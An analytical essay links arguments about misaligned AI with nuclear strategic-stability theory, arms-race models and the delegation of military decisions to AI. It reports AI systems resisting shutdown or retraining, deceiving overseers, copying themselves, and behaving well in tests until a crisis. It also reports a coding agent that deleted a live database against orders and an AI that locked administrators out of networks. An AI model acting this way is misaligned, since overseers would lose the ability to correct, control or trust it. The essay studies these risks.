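# What strategic-stability analysis adds to the case about misaligned AI

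## What do the misalignment argument and strategic-stability analysis each say?

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the argument that misaligned AI could end in catastrophe, usually by describing a developer who builds a system with the wrong goals and cannot stop it. Strategic stability, a term from the study of nuclear weapons, means that rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for arms that would make a first strike advantageous. Economists and political scientists developed that theory separately, from the late 1950s onward, with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind.

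### The misalignment argument in steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two foundations of the misalignment argument. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends one of them, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a brilliant planner could, without contradiction, aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis concerns what is possible and leaves open how hard it would be to give a system one goal rather than another.

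Bostrom's other foundation, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with almost any goal. A system can do more for its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. It also has a reason to resist having its goals rewritten, since it would then stop working towards its present ones. On Bostrom's account, a capable system therefore has a reason to obstruct both of the remedies an operator would try, shutdown and retraining.

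In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) turned these ideas into an argument with six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The argument is outlined below.

1. Developers build capable, goal-directed systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power (scientific research, military strategy, persuasion), they make and carry out plans, and their picture of the world is good enough to show them what holding power would achieve. Developers have strong incentives to build them because such systems are useful.
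2. Some of the systems have goals that differ from the intended ones. The premise here is that a system that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than one that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy.
3. Once deployed, some of these systems meet circumstances in which they seek power, by acquiring money or computers, copying themselves, deceiving their overseers or resisting shutdown.
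4. People fail to correct them, and the failures add up until humanity has permanently lost its power over its own future.

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that is unintended but still competent. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a poor presentation. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, because it was pursuing the right goal. Not all misalignment threatens the world. Carlsmith imagines a system in charge of a power grid that, in certain storms, supplies one town and neglects another. This could do real harm, but the system does not try to gain or keep influence, and the engineers can take it off the grid.

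The argument therefore depends heavily on the step from wrong goals to power-seeking. Critics object that many intelligent humans have no great desire for power. Carlsmith replies that this reflects their circumstances. Most people don't start a company in the hope of making a billion dollars, but would cross the street to collect a cheque for that amount. He takes more seriously the possibility that training, which penalises visible grabs for power, will produce systems that never consider them. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and says this is one of the parts of the argument where abstractions are more likely to mislead.

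Correction is the other weak point. Some failures would be easy to correct, such as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be harder to stop. Early failures might alert everyone in time, but a repair can hide the fault, since a developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Carlsmith multiplied rough probabilities for his premises and estimated about a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. In 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent, and he calls it highly unstable.

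### Three degrees of loss of control

The misalignment argument warns of loss of control, which means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it. The term covers everything from a nuisance to human extinction. To divide up that range, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted an official or expert definition of loss of control. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, then sorted events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

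Stix and colleagues use *deviation* for events that cause limited harm and that people can easily contain. Their example is a coding system that wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps great sacrifice. In one scenario, taken from the think tank RAND, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical networks. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and staff pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. *Strict* loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Because none was a deviation, Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control proper. They set the lower threshold for loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a US government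 assessment of national risks.

The scheme is rough. Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so there is no separate category for harm that is mild but unstoppable. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, although Carlsmith's argument concludes with that outcome, in which people may be alive but have no say. The middle category is still useful because most of what strategists worry about falls into it. Another bounded case they suggest is an AI system that escalates a military conflict until the two sides bomb each other. How far such a conflict spreads depends heavily on what the two governments do next.

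### Strategic stability and the fear of surprise attack

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines a situation as strategically stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War remains possible, but it should come only if somebody deliberately chooses it. The essay adds that the idea is much clearer in the abstract than in any particular case.

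In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its classic form. He examined how a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other fears, and whether this could happen to two rational players who fully understand their predicament.

Two governments that both prefer peace can still go to war, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a crisis, both lose nothing if peace holds. A government that strikes first loses 40, and one that waits and is attacked loses 100. Each should therefore strike only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40 per cent. Both wait if each trusts the other to wait, but if each expects the other to strike, both strike and so confirm each other's expectations.

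Now let neither government be sure what kind of opponent it faces.

| Kind of government | Chance that the opponent is of this kind | Loss from suffering the first blow | When it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 15% | any | always |
| Exposed (its forces sit in the open) | 30% | 400 | if it puts the risk of attack above 10% |
| Ordinary | 55% | 100 | if it puts the risk of attack above 40% |

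Suppose both governments are in fact ordinary. Each starts with a 15 per cent risk that the other is hostile, which is too low to justify a strike. But an exposed government would attack at that level of risk, because its limit is 10 per cent. An ordinary government must therefore add the chance that the other is exposed to the chance that it is hostile, which raises the risk of attack to 45 per cent. This is above its own limit of 40 per cent, so it strikes. The other government reasons the same way and strikes too. Both preferred peace and neither made a mistake, but they are at war only because each expected the other to attack.

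If 20 per cent of governments were exposed instead of 30, the risk would stop rising at 35 per cent and both would wait. Weapons also affect the outcome. Forces that can survive a first strike make waiting less dangerous, which is why Cold War strategists cared so much about missiles in underground silos and on submarines. If such forces cut the loss from 100 to 80, an ordinary government strikes only when the risk is above 50 per cent, so a risk of 45 per cent is no longer enough. Technology can also make waiting more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* discusses AI-assisted tracking of submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave governments feeling exposed again.

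The security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in the 1970s, works over years, whereas Schelling's problem plays out in hours or days. Steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. For example, a state that only wants secure borders may try to control the territory just beyond them, and neighbours with a stake in that territory see this as expansion. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

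Once fighting or a crisis has begun, strategists separate the ways in which it can grow by what the actor intended:

- Escalation is *deliberate* when a government knowingly crosses a line, for instance by bombing a capital it had so far spared.
- It is *inadvertent* when a government means to do what it does but crosses a line it did not know the other side had drawn. An air force might destroy a radar station to clear a path for its planes, unaware that the enemy relies on the same station for warning of nuclear attack.
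- It is *accidental* when nobody in authority intended the act at all, as when a missile goes off course or a unit fires without orders.

Real events do not always fit into one category. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely showed an American missile attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. If they had believed the alarm and launched, the launch would have been a deliberate decision with an accidental cause. The side under attack also sees only the act and has to guess the intention.

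### Why rational states fight

Fear of surprise is one route to war. The political scientist James Fearon gave a more general account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that could foresee its likely result should both do better by dividing what they dispute to match that result, without fighting. Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to do this, and found essentially two answers that do not assume anyone is irrational.

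The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* considers a strong state with an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, fighting is worth 70 on average to the strong state (80 minus 10) and 10 to the weak one (20 minus 10). Any settlement that gives the strong state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than war. In general, if the strong state wins with probability *p*, and war costs it *a* and the weak state *b* as shares of the prize, both do better with any division that gives the strong state between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, a range of width *a* + *b*.

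Private information can eliminate the range of deals that both states prefer to war. Suppose the weak state has a secret defence that cuts its enemy's chance of winning to 50 per cent. The weak state now expects 40 from war and will concede at most 60. The strong state still believes its chance is 80 per cent and insists on at least 70, so no division satisfies both. The weak state could announce its defence, but a state without one would gain by making the same claim, so the strong state may not believe it. Demonstrating the defence might show the enemy how to defeat it.

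The other cause is a commitment that nobody can trust. Suppose two evenly matched states hide nothing from each other, and both know that from next year one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. The declining state can expect 40 from a war today. After the shift, its rival will settle for no less than 80, which leaves at most 20. The rising state may sincerely promise to keep taking only half, and both would gain if it kept that promise, but nobody can enforce it next year. If the new division will last long enough, no concession now can make up the difference, so the declining state has a reason to fight while the odds are even. Strategists call this preventive war, and they use pre-emption to mean a strike against an attack that seems imminent.

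*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both causes to a contest for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It gives more weight to untrustworthy commitments, because a state about to gain an overwhelming advantage has no obvious way to guarantee how it will act afterwards. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal to deter attempts to gain such an advantage by threatening sabotage, starts from a similar fear. The bargaining model explains how bargaining can break down but doesn't estimate how often it does. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that most conflicts do not end in war.

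### The system and the actors around it

People who study misalignment ask what goals an AI system's training produced, how the system will behave in circumstances nobody tested, and whether its operators can correct it. People who study strategic stability ask what each of several frightened governments will do, given what it expects of the others. In the first-strike example, the two governments can reach war even if all their weapons work exactly as intended. Misalignment is dangerous even without rival governments, since a misaligned system could in principle disempower a world that had only one.

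Both analyses are explicit about what they leave out. Carlsmith discusses competition between developers as a reason for hasty deployment, but the alignment problem he analyses is that of making AI behave as some designer or group of designers intends. He sets aside the case of many parties who each delegate to many systems. Others have argued that this case should come first, but he disagrees and says he would feel substantially better about the future if the simpler problem were solved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by contrast, covers only algorithms built for specific tasks. It excludes artificial general intelligence, the kind of broadly capable system that could have plans of its own.

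Goldstein comes closest to joining the two, since he takes Fearon's model of bargaining between states and replaces one of the states with AI systems. He finds both of the model's causes of war especially likely in this case, because people can hardly measure what an AI system is able to do and because its abilities may grow quickly. He also notes that the model wouldn't apply to a system vastly stronger than humanity, which would have no need to bargain. But his main analysis treats humanity as a single party, whereas a crisis between nuclear powers would involve at least two, each watching the other as closely as it watches the AI.

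## How much did misalignment arguments already say about rivalry?

People who write about misaligned AI have long discussed races between developers, although their usual story has only one developer. Bostrom and two colleagues published a mathematical model of an AI race in 2013, and later authors used competition to explain why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. They wrote much less about what rivals might do to each other's systems, or about an AI that takes advantage of the rivalry.

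### The race to be first

Most of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what happens once machines begin to outstrip people, and what an AI could do after gaining a decisive advantage. Rivals matter mainly before that point. A late chapter describes a "race dynamic" in which several projects are close to building AI, the first will gain a great deal, and each may give up safety for a better chance of winning. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, lists the benefits Bostrom expects from collaboration, including slower progress, more sharing of ideas about safety, and less damage from conflict over the race.

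The mathematics comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper he had co-written the year before. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

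Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *se*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*),

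or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 1, each takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the risk of disaster can rise when the teams know more. If capability counts for somewhat more (µ = 1.5), their formulas give two hostile teams a 25 per cent risk when neither knows either team's capability, 50 per cent when each knows only its own, and about 52 per cent when both know both. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble.

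Fearon's theory of war suggests the opposite, because in it secrecy prevents deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. Openness between rivals might therefore make war less likely and careless development more likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays by security scholars, contains the same disagreement. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race could make relations between states more stable, since the main danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals have. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners.

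The race model leaves out a lot. It treats each team as a single decision-maker, and the AI as a chance outcome rather than something with plans of its own. Teams can't sabotage each other, and nobody can switch the AI off. Brundage had other complaints about Bostrom's version, in comments that *Superintelligence 28* reproduces. He thought it was probably too simple to fit reality well, and doubted that safety and capability trade off so neatly, since customers may reward careful firms. He also asked for research on how AI development, national security and market competition affect one another.

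### Why anyone would deploy a dangerous system

Carlsmith's argument fails if developers decline to use systems they can't trust, so he has to explain why they might use them anyway. He says they might be tempted by profit, prestige, power for their country, or the wish to keep up with a competitor or stop somebody else from deploying first. Competition can also lead a developer to cut back on safety when it would take more time if its lead were secure. Its competitors then do the same, which gives it a reason to cut further. He adds that in a military conflict, some people may knowingly accept a real risk of their own death or permanent loss of power.

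Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or military strategies in exchange for food and entertainment. Everyone knows the chimpanzees might seize power given the chance. But people who refuse to use them lose elections and fall behind their military rivals, so the chimpanzees gradually gain influence. He doesn't think such races are inevitable. Drug companies compete hard to be first without a collapse in safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces set a high enough minimum safety standard.

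Two other points in his account bear on rivalry, but he develops neither very far. He expects cautious developers to remain under pressure even after early failures have alerted the world, because incautious ones will carry on. He also briefly mentions that an AI could gain power by spreading conflict and mistrust, or by backing particular politicians, dictators or terrorists. He treats the people who decide on deployment as unified, "for simplicity", which leaves out disagreements between a laboratory's engineers and its managers, or between a ministry and its armed forces.

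The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described more of the surrounding world in *What failure looks like* (2019). He gives two ways people could lose control after deploying AI widely. In one, AI makes organisations much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Some states may try to slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

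In Christiano's other scenario, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well while that is the best way to get it. They stop behaving well once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano thinks this would probably happen during a period of weakness, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Rivalry between states can therefore give the systems their opportunity, but he does not describe an AI that provokes the conflict.

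The table compares how these authors treat competition, deployment and correction. A factor is *modelled* if the author works out how it changes the result, in equations or in a step-by-step argument, and *named* if the author mentions it without such an analysis.

| Text | Time pressure | Institutional incentives | Sabotage by adversaries | Cost of shutdown under rivalry | An AI that exploits rivalry |
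|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, on the race dynamic | Modelled: projects give up safety to win | Absent: each project acts as one player | Named: damage from conflict over the race | Named: collaboration would allow slower progress | Absent: the race is over once someone builds the AI |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Modelled: hostile teams take fewer precautions | Absent: each team makes a single choice | Absent: teams can only outrun each other | Absent: the winner has no option to stop | Absent: the AI works or causes a disaster |
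| Christiano | Named: fast progress makes the problems worse | Modelled: organisations pursue what they can measure | Named: a cyberattack could set off the collapse | Named: states that brake fall behind | Named: AI systems may turn on people during a conflict |
| Carlsmith | Modelled: one developer's cuts to safety provoke others | Named: profit and prestige, with unified decision-makers | Absent: rivals compete but don't attack each other's systems | Named: incautious developers carry on after a warning | Named: an AI could spread conflict or back a dictator |

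The charge of neglect is therefore wrong about racing and largely right about sabotage. The texts mention shutdown and an AI that exploits rivalry but don't develop either subject. The column on time pressure also slightly overstates their coverage, because all four texts discuss developers who have months or years and want more, whereas nuclear strategists worry about a commander who has minutes.

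States have since become more central to the argument. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicts a race between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for such a race as a prisoner's dilemma and say that only the order of the payoffs matters. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because it leaves out how much a country endangers itself by racing.

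Their list of those dangers includes a takeover by misaligned AI and a preventive war. They argue that the two rest on different assumptions, so a reader who doubts one still has to worry about the other. This is a good reason to avoid racing, but a list of separate risks can't show how one might cause another.

### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already explained in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) why such connections are easy to miss. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. *Misuse* is when people use AI unethically, for instance to make fake videos for political disruption. An *accident* is when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misaligned AI would count as an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain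 of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that went wrong.

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" proposed the term *structural risk* for cases in which a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Its historical example is the European railways of 1914. The timetables interlocked, so governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped cause and widen the First World War. Nobody had misused the trains, and they worked as intended. An AI that tracked missiles and submarines very well could have a similar effect by reviving the fear of surprise attack that Schelling analysed.

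Competition can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

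Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that a risk is structural if the danger would stay much the same had one of the people involved behaved differently. By this test the Uber crash is a mixed case. An engineer who insisted on leaving the automatic braking on might have saved that pedestrian, but everyone else in the industry would still have faced the same pressures.

Calling a risk "structural" can also let people off too lightly. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. But a developer that releases a system it distrusts because a rival might release one first is still to blame, even though it is responding to pressure.

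Dafoe, who made this criticism with Zwetsloot, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed and which had published the race model. A research agenda written mainly by Dafoe made the political dynamics between firms, governments and others one of its main subjects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the work, and noted that most had been slow to take an interest in AI.

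Those who did take an interest often overlooked misalignment instead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that scholars of international relations have concentrated overwhelmingly on AI built for narrow tasks. They argue that a country racing towards superintelligence could be overtaken or provoke a war, as in older arms races, but could also lose control of the AI. They call any analysis that ignores this last danger "drastically incomplete". Even in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which is about general AI, the editors note that "stability" usually refers to conflict between states.

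### In defence of the single developer

A defender of the one-developer story can reply that it isolates the technical problem. If one careful developer with no competitors can't make an AI pursue the goals the developer intends, peace between governments won't solve that problem, though it may allow more time to work on it. Christiano, who imagines AI spread across the economy, says that very fast progress would produce essentially the same problems inside a single laboratory.

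A balance between many AI powers would also not remove the need for alignment. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* expresses doubt that such a balance would do much to stop one power from dominating later, and argues that it would make alignment much more difficult.

A bolder version of the defence is that rivalry wouldn't matter if alignment were solved. We can test this in the race model, because racing is dangerous there only if precautions slow a team down. Suppose full safety lowers a team's score by *k* points instead of 1, so that its score is *c* − *ks*. The same reasoning as before then gives *s* = µ/(*ken*). With µ = 1, even fully hostile teams will take full precautions if *k* is low enough, which means at most 1/2 for two teams and 1/5 for five.

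The bolder claim holds only for a solution that adds little delay and barely reduces performance. A developer who is afraid of losing may not use one that works but is slow or expensive, just as Uber's engineers had a working brake and did not use it.

It also fails where the danger doesn't come from the AI's goals. A system that finds submarines exactly as its owners wish still exposes the other side's deterrent, and AI systems that obey hostile governments could still fight one another. "Solved" here means that an AI does what some person or group intends, and governments intend different things.

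The simplification does the least harm to the part of the misalignment argument about how a system comes to have the wrong goals. A rival can shorten the time for training and testing, but it doesn't change what a given training method produces. The part about correcting a system suffers most. A lone developer that switches off a faulty system loses time and money, but a developer in a race may also lose its position, and its response to the fault will depend on what it expects its rivals to do.

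## Why would a state deliberately hand decisions to an AI system?

In the usual misalignment story, an AI system gains power by deceiving its overseers or escaping from them. A government may also give it power on purpose, because it fears that people will respond to an attack too late. Delegation means letting an AI system choose or act where a person did before. It can be partial. A navy might let a computer fire at incoming missiles but still require a captain's order to attack another ship. If an officer approves targets one by one from a list drawn up by an AI system, the officer makes the final decision, but the system has chosen which targets the officer considers.

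### How much time people have

A military response has four stages. Sensors detect something unusual, analysts or computers assess what it is, someone with authority decides what to do, and the order goes out to the forces. A delay at one stage leaves less time for the others.

A land-based nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites can detect the heat of its engines within a minute or so, but ground radar can't confirm the attack until the warheads rise above the horizon, many minutes later. Officers have to rule out a fault, reach the president and explain the options. If the president wants to launch American missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, the order must also reach the crews in time. That leaves the president perhaps ten minutes to decide, and less if the attack comes from a submarine near the coast. In his memoir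 *An American Life* (1990), Ronald Reagan complained of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

Air defence at sea allows even less time. A missile flying a few metres above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is about 28 kilometres from a radar mounted 20 metres up. It covers that distance in about a minute and a half just below the speed of sound, or in about 40 seconds at twice the speed of sound.

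Attacks on computer networks vary more in speed. David Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the Slammer worm, a self-copying program, infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Human intruders usually take longer. The security company CrowdStrike reported in its *2025 Global Threat Report* that criminals who broke into one machine took 48 minutes on average to move to others on the same network, but the fastest took 51 seconds.

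Some of these deadlines are stricter than others. A ship has to shoot down a missile before it hits, but a president whose submarines will survive an attack can wait for the first explosion and still retaliate. The ten-minute limit applies mainly to weapons that the attack would destroy. The time a government has therefore depends partly on which weapons it chose to build, as in the earlier example of missiles in silos and on submarines.

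### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the central problem of nuclear command as an "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want their weapons always to work when they give a proper order, and never to go off without one, whether through accident, theft or an officer acting alone. Measures that help with one aim often harm the other. If a weapon needs a code from the capital, an officer can't fire it alone, but nobody can fire it if an attack destroys the capital before the code is sent. Giving the officer the code in advance solves that problem but lets the officer fire without an order.

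In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower accepted some of this risk by authorising certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him or left no time to consult him. Strategists call this predelegation. The commanders still had to judge whether these conditions applied, and Eisenhower was relying on experienced officers who could recognise when something looked wrong.

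The Soviet Perimeter system moved part of that judgement to a machine. The political scientist Michael Horowitz describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. On most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it notified the General Staff and checked for a reply. If no reply came, it transferred launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States. Perimeter didn't use machine learning, and experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The American system also automated the last stage. Once a person had activated the launch message, machines carried it to commanders in the field.

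A system like Perimeter could make leaders less hasty. If they trust that retaliation will follow even if they are killed, they have less reason to launch at the first warning. This benefit depends on the system correctly detecting both a nuclear attack and the loss of the leadership. If it made a false detection during a communications failure, the decision to retaliate could bypass the people who would have caught the mistake.

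Navies have delegated firing to machines for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without an order for each shot. The crew decides when to put it in automatic mode and can switch it off. This delegation is narrow, limited to a short range and to objects that fly like missiles.

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show why navies have found it difficult to balance the risk of failing to fire when necessary against the risk of firing by mistake. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. The next year the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its crew believed that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's own computers showed an aircraft climbing.

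A government may also turn to a machine because it distrusts its own forces. Horowitz argues that autocratic leaders may want fewer people between themselves and a nuclear launch, because a soldier who secretly opposes the regime might disobey. Such a refusal would violate what Feaver calls the "always" requirement, that weapons always work when leaders order their use. But the same independence allowed Stanislav Petrov to distrust the false Soviet alarm of 1983.

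### When delegation pays

An example with invented numbers shows how a government might weigh the two kinds of failure. Acting too late costs it 100, and a wrong action, such as shooting down a harmless aircraft, costs 1,000. When people decide in time, they choose the wrong action 1 per cent of the time. The AI system is never late, but it chooses wrongly 3 per cent of the time. Let *p* be the chance that people are too late. The average cost of leaving the decision with people is

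100*p* + (1 − *p*) × 1% × 1,000 = 10 + 90*p*,

and the average cost of delegating is 3% × 1,000 = 30. Delegation pays once *p* is above about 22 per cent. The government would then have a sound reason to choose a system that makes three times as many mistakes as its officers.

If a wrong action instead means a loss of 10,000, delegation is never the better choice, even if people are certain to be too late. The AI system's average loss is 300. The average loss with people deciding is 100 however often they are late, because their 1 per cent error rate produces the same average loss as being late.

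More generally, let lateness cost *L* and a wrong action cost *W*, and let people and the AI system err at rates *h* and *a*, with *a* the higher. Delegation pays when

*p* > (*a* − *h*)*W* / (*L* − *hW*),

provided that *L* is greater than *aW*. If it isn't, the AI system's mistakes cost more on average than being late every time. The table changes the numbers in the example.

| Change to the example | Delegation pays if people are too late |
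|---|---|
| None | more than 22% of the time |
| The AI system errs 2% of the time | more than 11% of the time |
| Acting late costs 50 | more than 50% of the time |
| Acting late costs 25 | never |
| A wrong action costs 10,000 | never |
| A wrong action costs 10,000 and the AI system errs 0.5% of the time | at any rate, since it now errs less than people do |

Whether a government delegates can also depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose two governments each find that their people act too late 15 per cent of the time if the other side relies on people, and 30 per cent of the time if the other side delegates and acts faster. Relying on people has an expected loss of 23.5 in the first case and 37 in the second, while delegating has an expected loss of 30 in both. If neither delegates, neither has a reason to start. But a government that puts the chance of the other delegating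 above about 48 per cent will delegate too. If both do, each has an expected loss of 30 instead of 23.5. As in Schelling's account of surprise attack, expectations alone can produce an outcome that both sides would rather avoid.

Attackers want speed too. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, claimed that cutting the time needed to find and strike a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Palantir sells such software, so Karp has an interest in the claim. But a government that believes him will expect its rivals to seek the same speed, which raises its estimate of *p*.

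In practice, the AI system's error rate is the hardest number to estimate. There is no large record of nuclear attacks to train on, so developers would have to use simulated data, which Horowitz warns makes flaws more likely. A misaligned system of the influence-seeking kind Christiano describes would also make few errors in tests and many more in a real crisis. The government would then hand over the decision in good faith, relying on an estimated error rate that was too low.

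### Why uncertainty may lead to caution

Horowitz, who was a senior Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, argues that uncertainty about AI can make states more reluctant to automate, especially with nuclear weapons. Many writers assume instead that states under pressure will automate too much. Leaders want to control how a conflict escalates and dislike arrangements that limit their choices. Armed forces want weapons that work, and a system with serious safety flaws does not work well. They also test their systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has slowed the American military's adoption of it.

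Suppose an AI system errs 3 per cent of the time in tests, but the government thinks its error rate in war is equally likely to be 3 or 9 per cent. The expected rate is then 6 per cent, and delegation is worthwhile only if people would be too late more than about 56 per cent of the time. The government could therefore hesitate to delegate even if the system is as good as the tests suggest.

American nuclear policy gives the argument some support. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers the assessment of an attack as well as the order to launch. When the air force was developing the B-21 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons, it planned for a crew on board. China and the United States have also jointly affirmed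 human control over nuclear weapons. Such statements show what governments want others to believe, and outsiders can't easily check whether governments keep to them in a crisis.

Horowitz expects states to be more cautious when they are confident in their second-strike forces, the weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate. In the example, such forces reduce the loss from acting late. If that loss falls from 100 to 50, people have to be too late half the time before delegation is worthwhile. States that feel vulnerable have more to gain from automation, and he mentions North Korea and Pakistan as possible cases. He also points to Russia, where President Vladimir Putin has spoken of an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. Observers dispute whether it exists and how close it is to deployment.

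Horowitz calls the evidence on AI in nuclear forces "nascent", so this pattern is a prediction, and states may act differently. His argument is also weaker outside the nuclear field. A mistaken shot at a drone does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, and armed forces can correct a flawed system over thousands of uses. States might therefore keep AI away from nuclear launches while using it widely in conventional war.

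Faster conventional war could also affect nuclear decisions. A government that fears losing within hours may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz describes this danger but argues that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, and that even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. His argument is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share radars and communications, as in the earlier radar station example.

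### Advice can shorten deliberation

Armed forces often describe their AI systems as decision support, meaning that the software organises information and suggests actions while a person keeps the authority to act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that this can still weaken human judgement. When analysis arrives within seconds, commanders may feel they have to respond just as quickly. They consult fewer people and have less time to check the result against other evidence, and political leaders may leave more decisions to lower levels. In a crisis, a rival may read a pause to check the analysis as weakness. People under pressure are also more likely to accept a machine's output, which is called automation bias.

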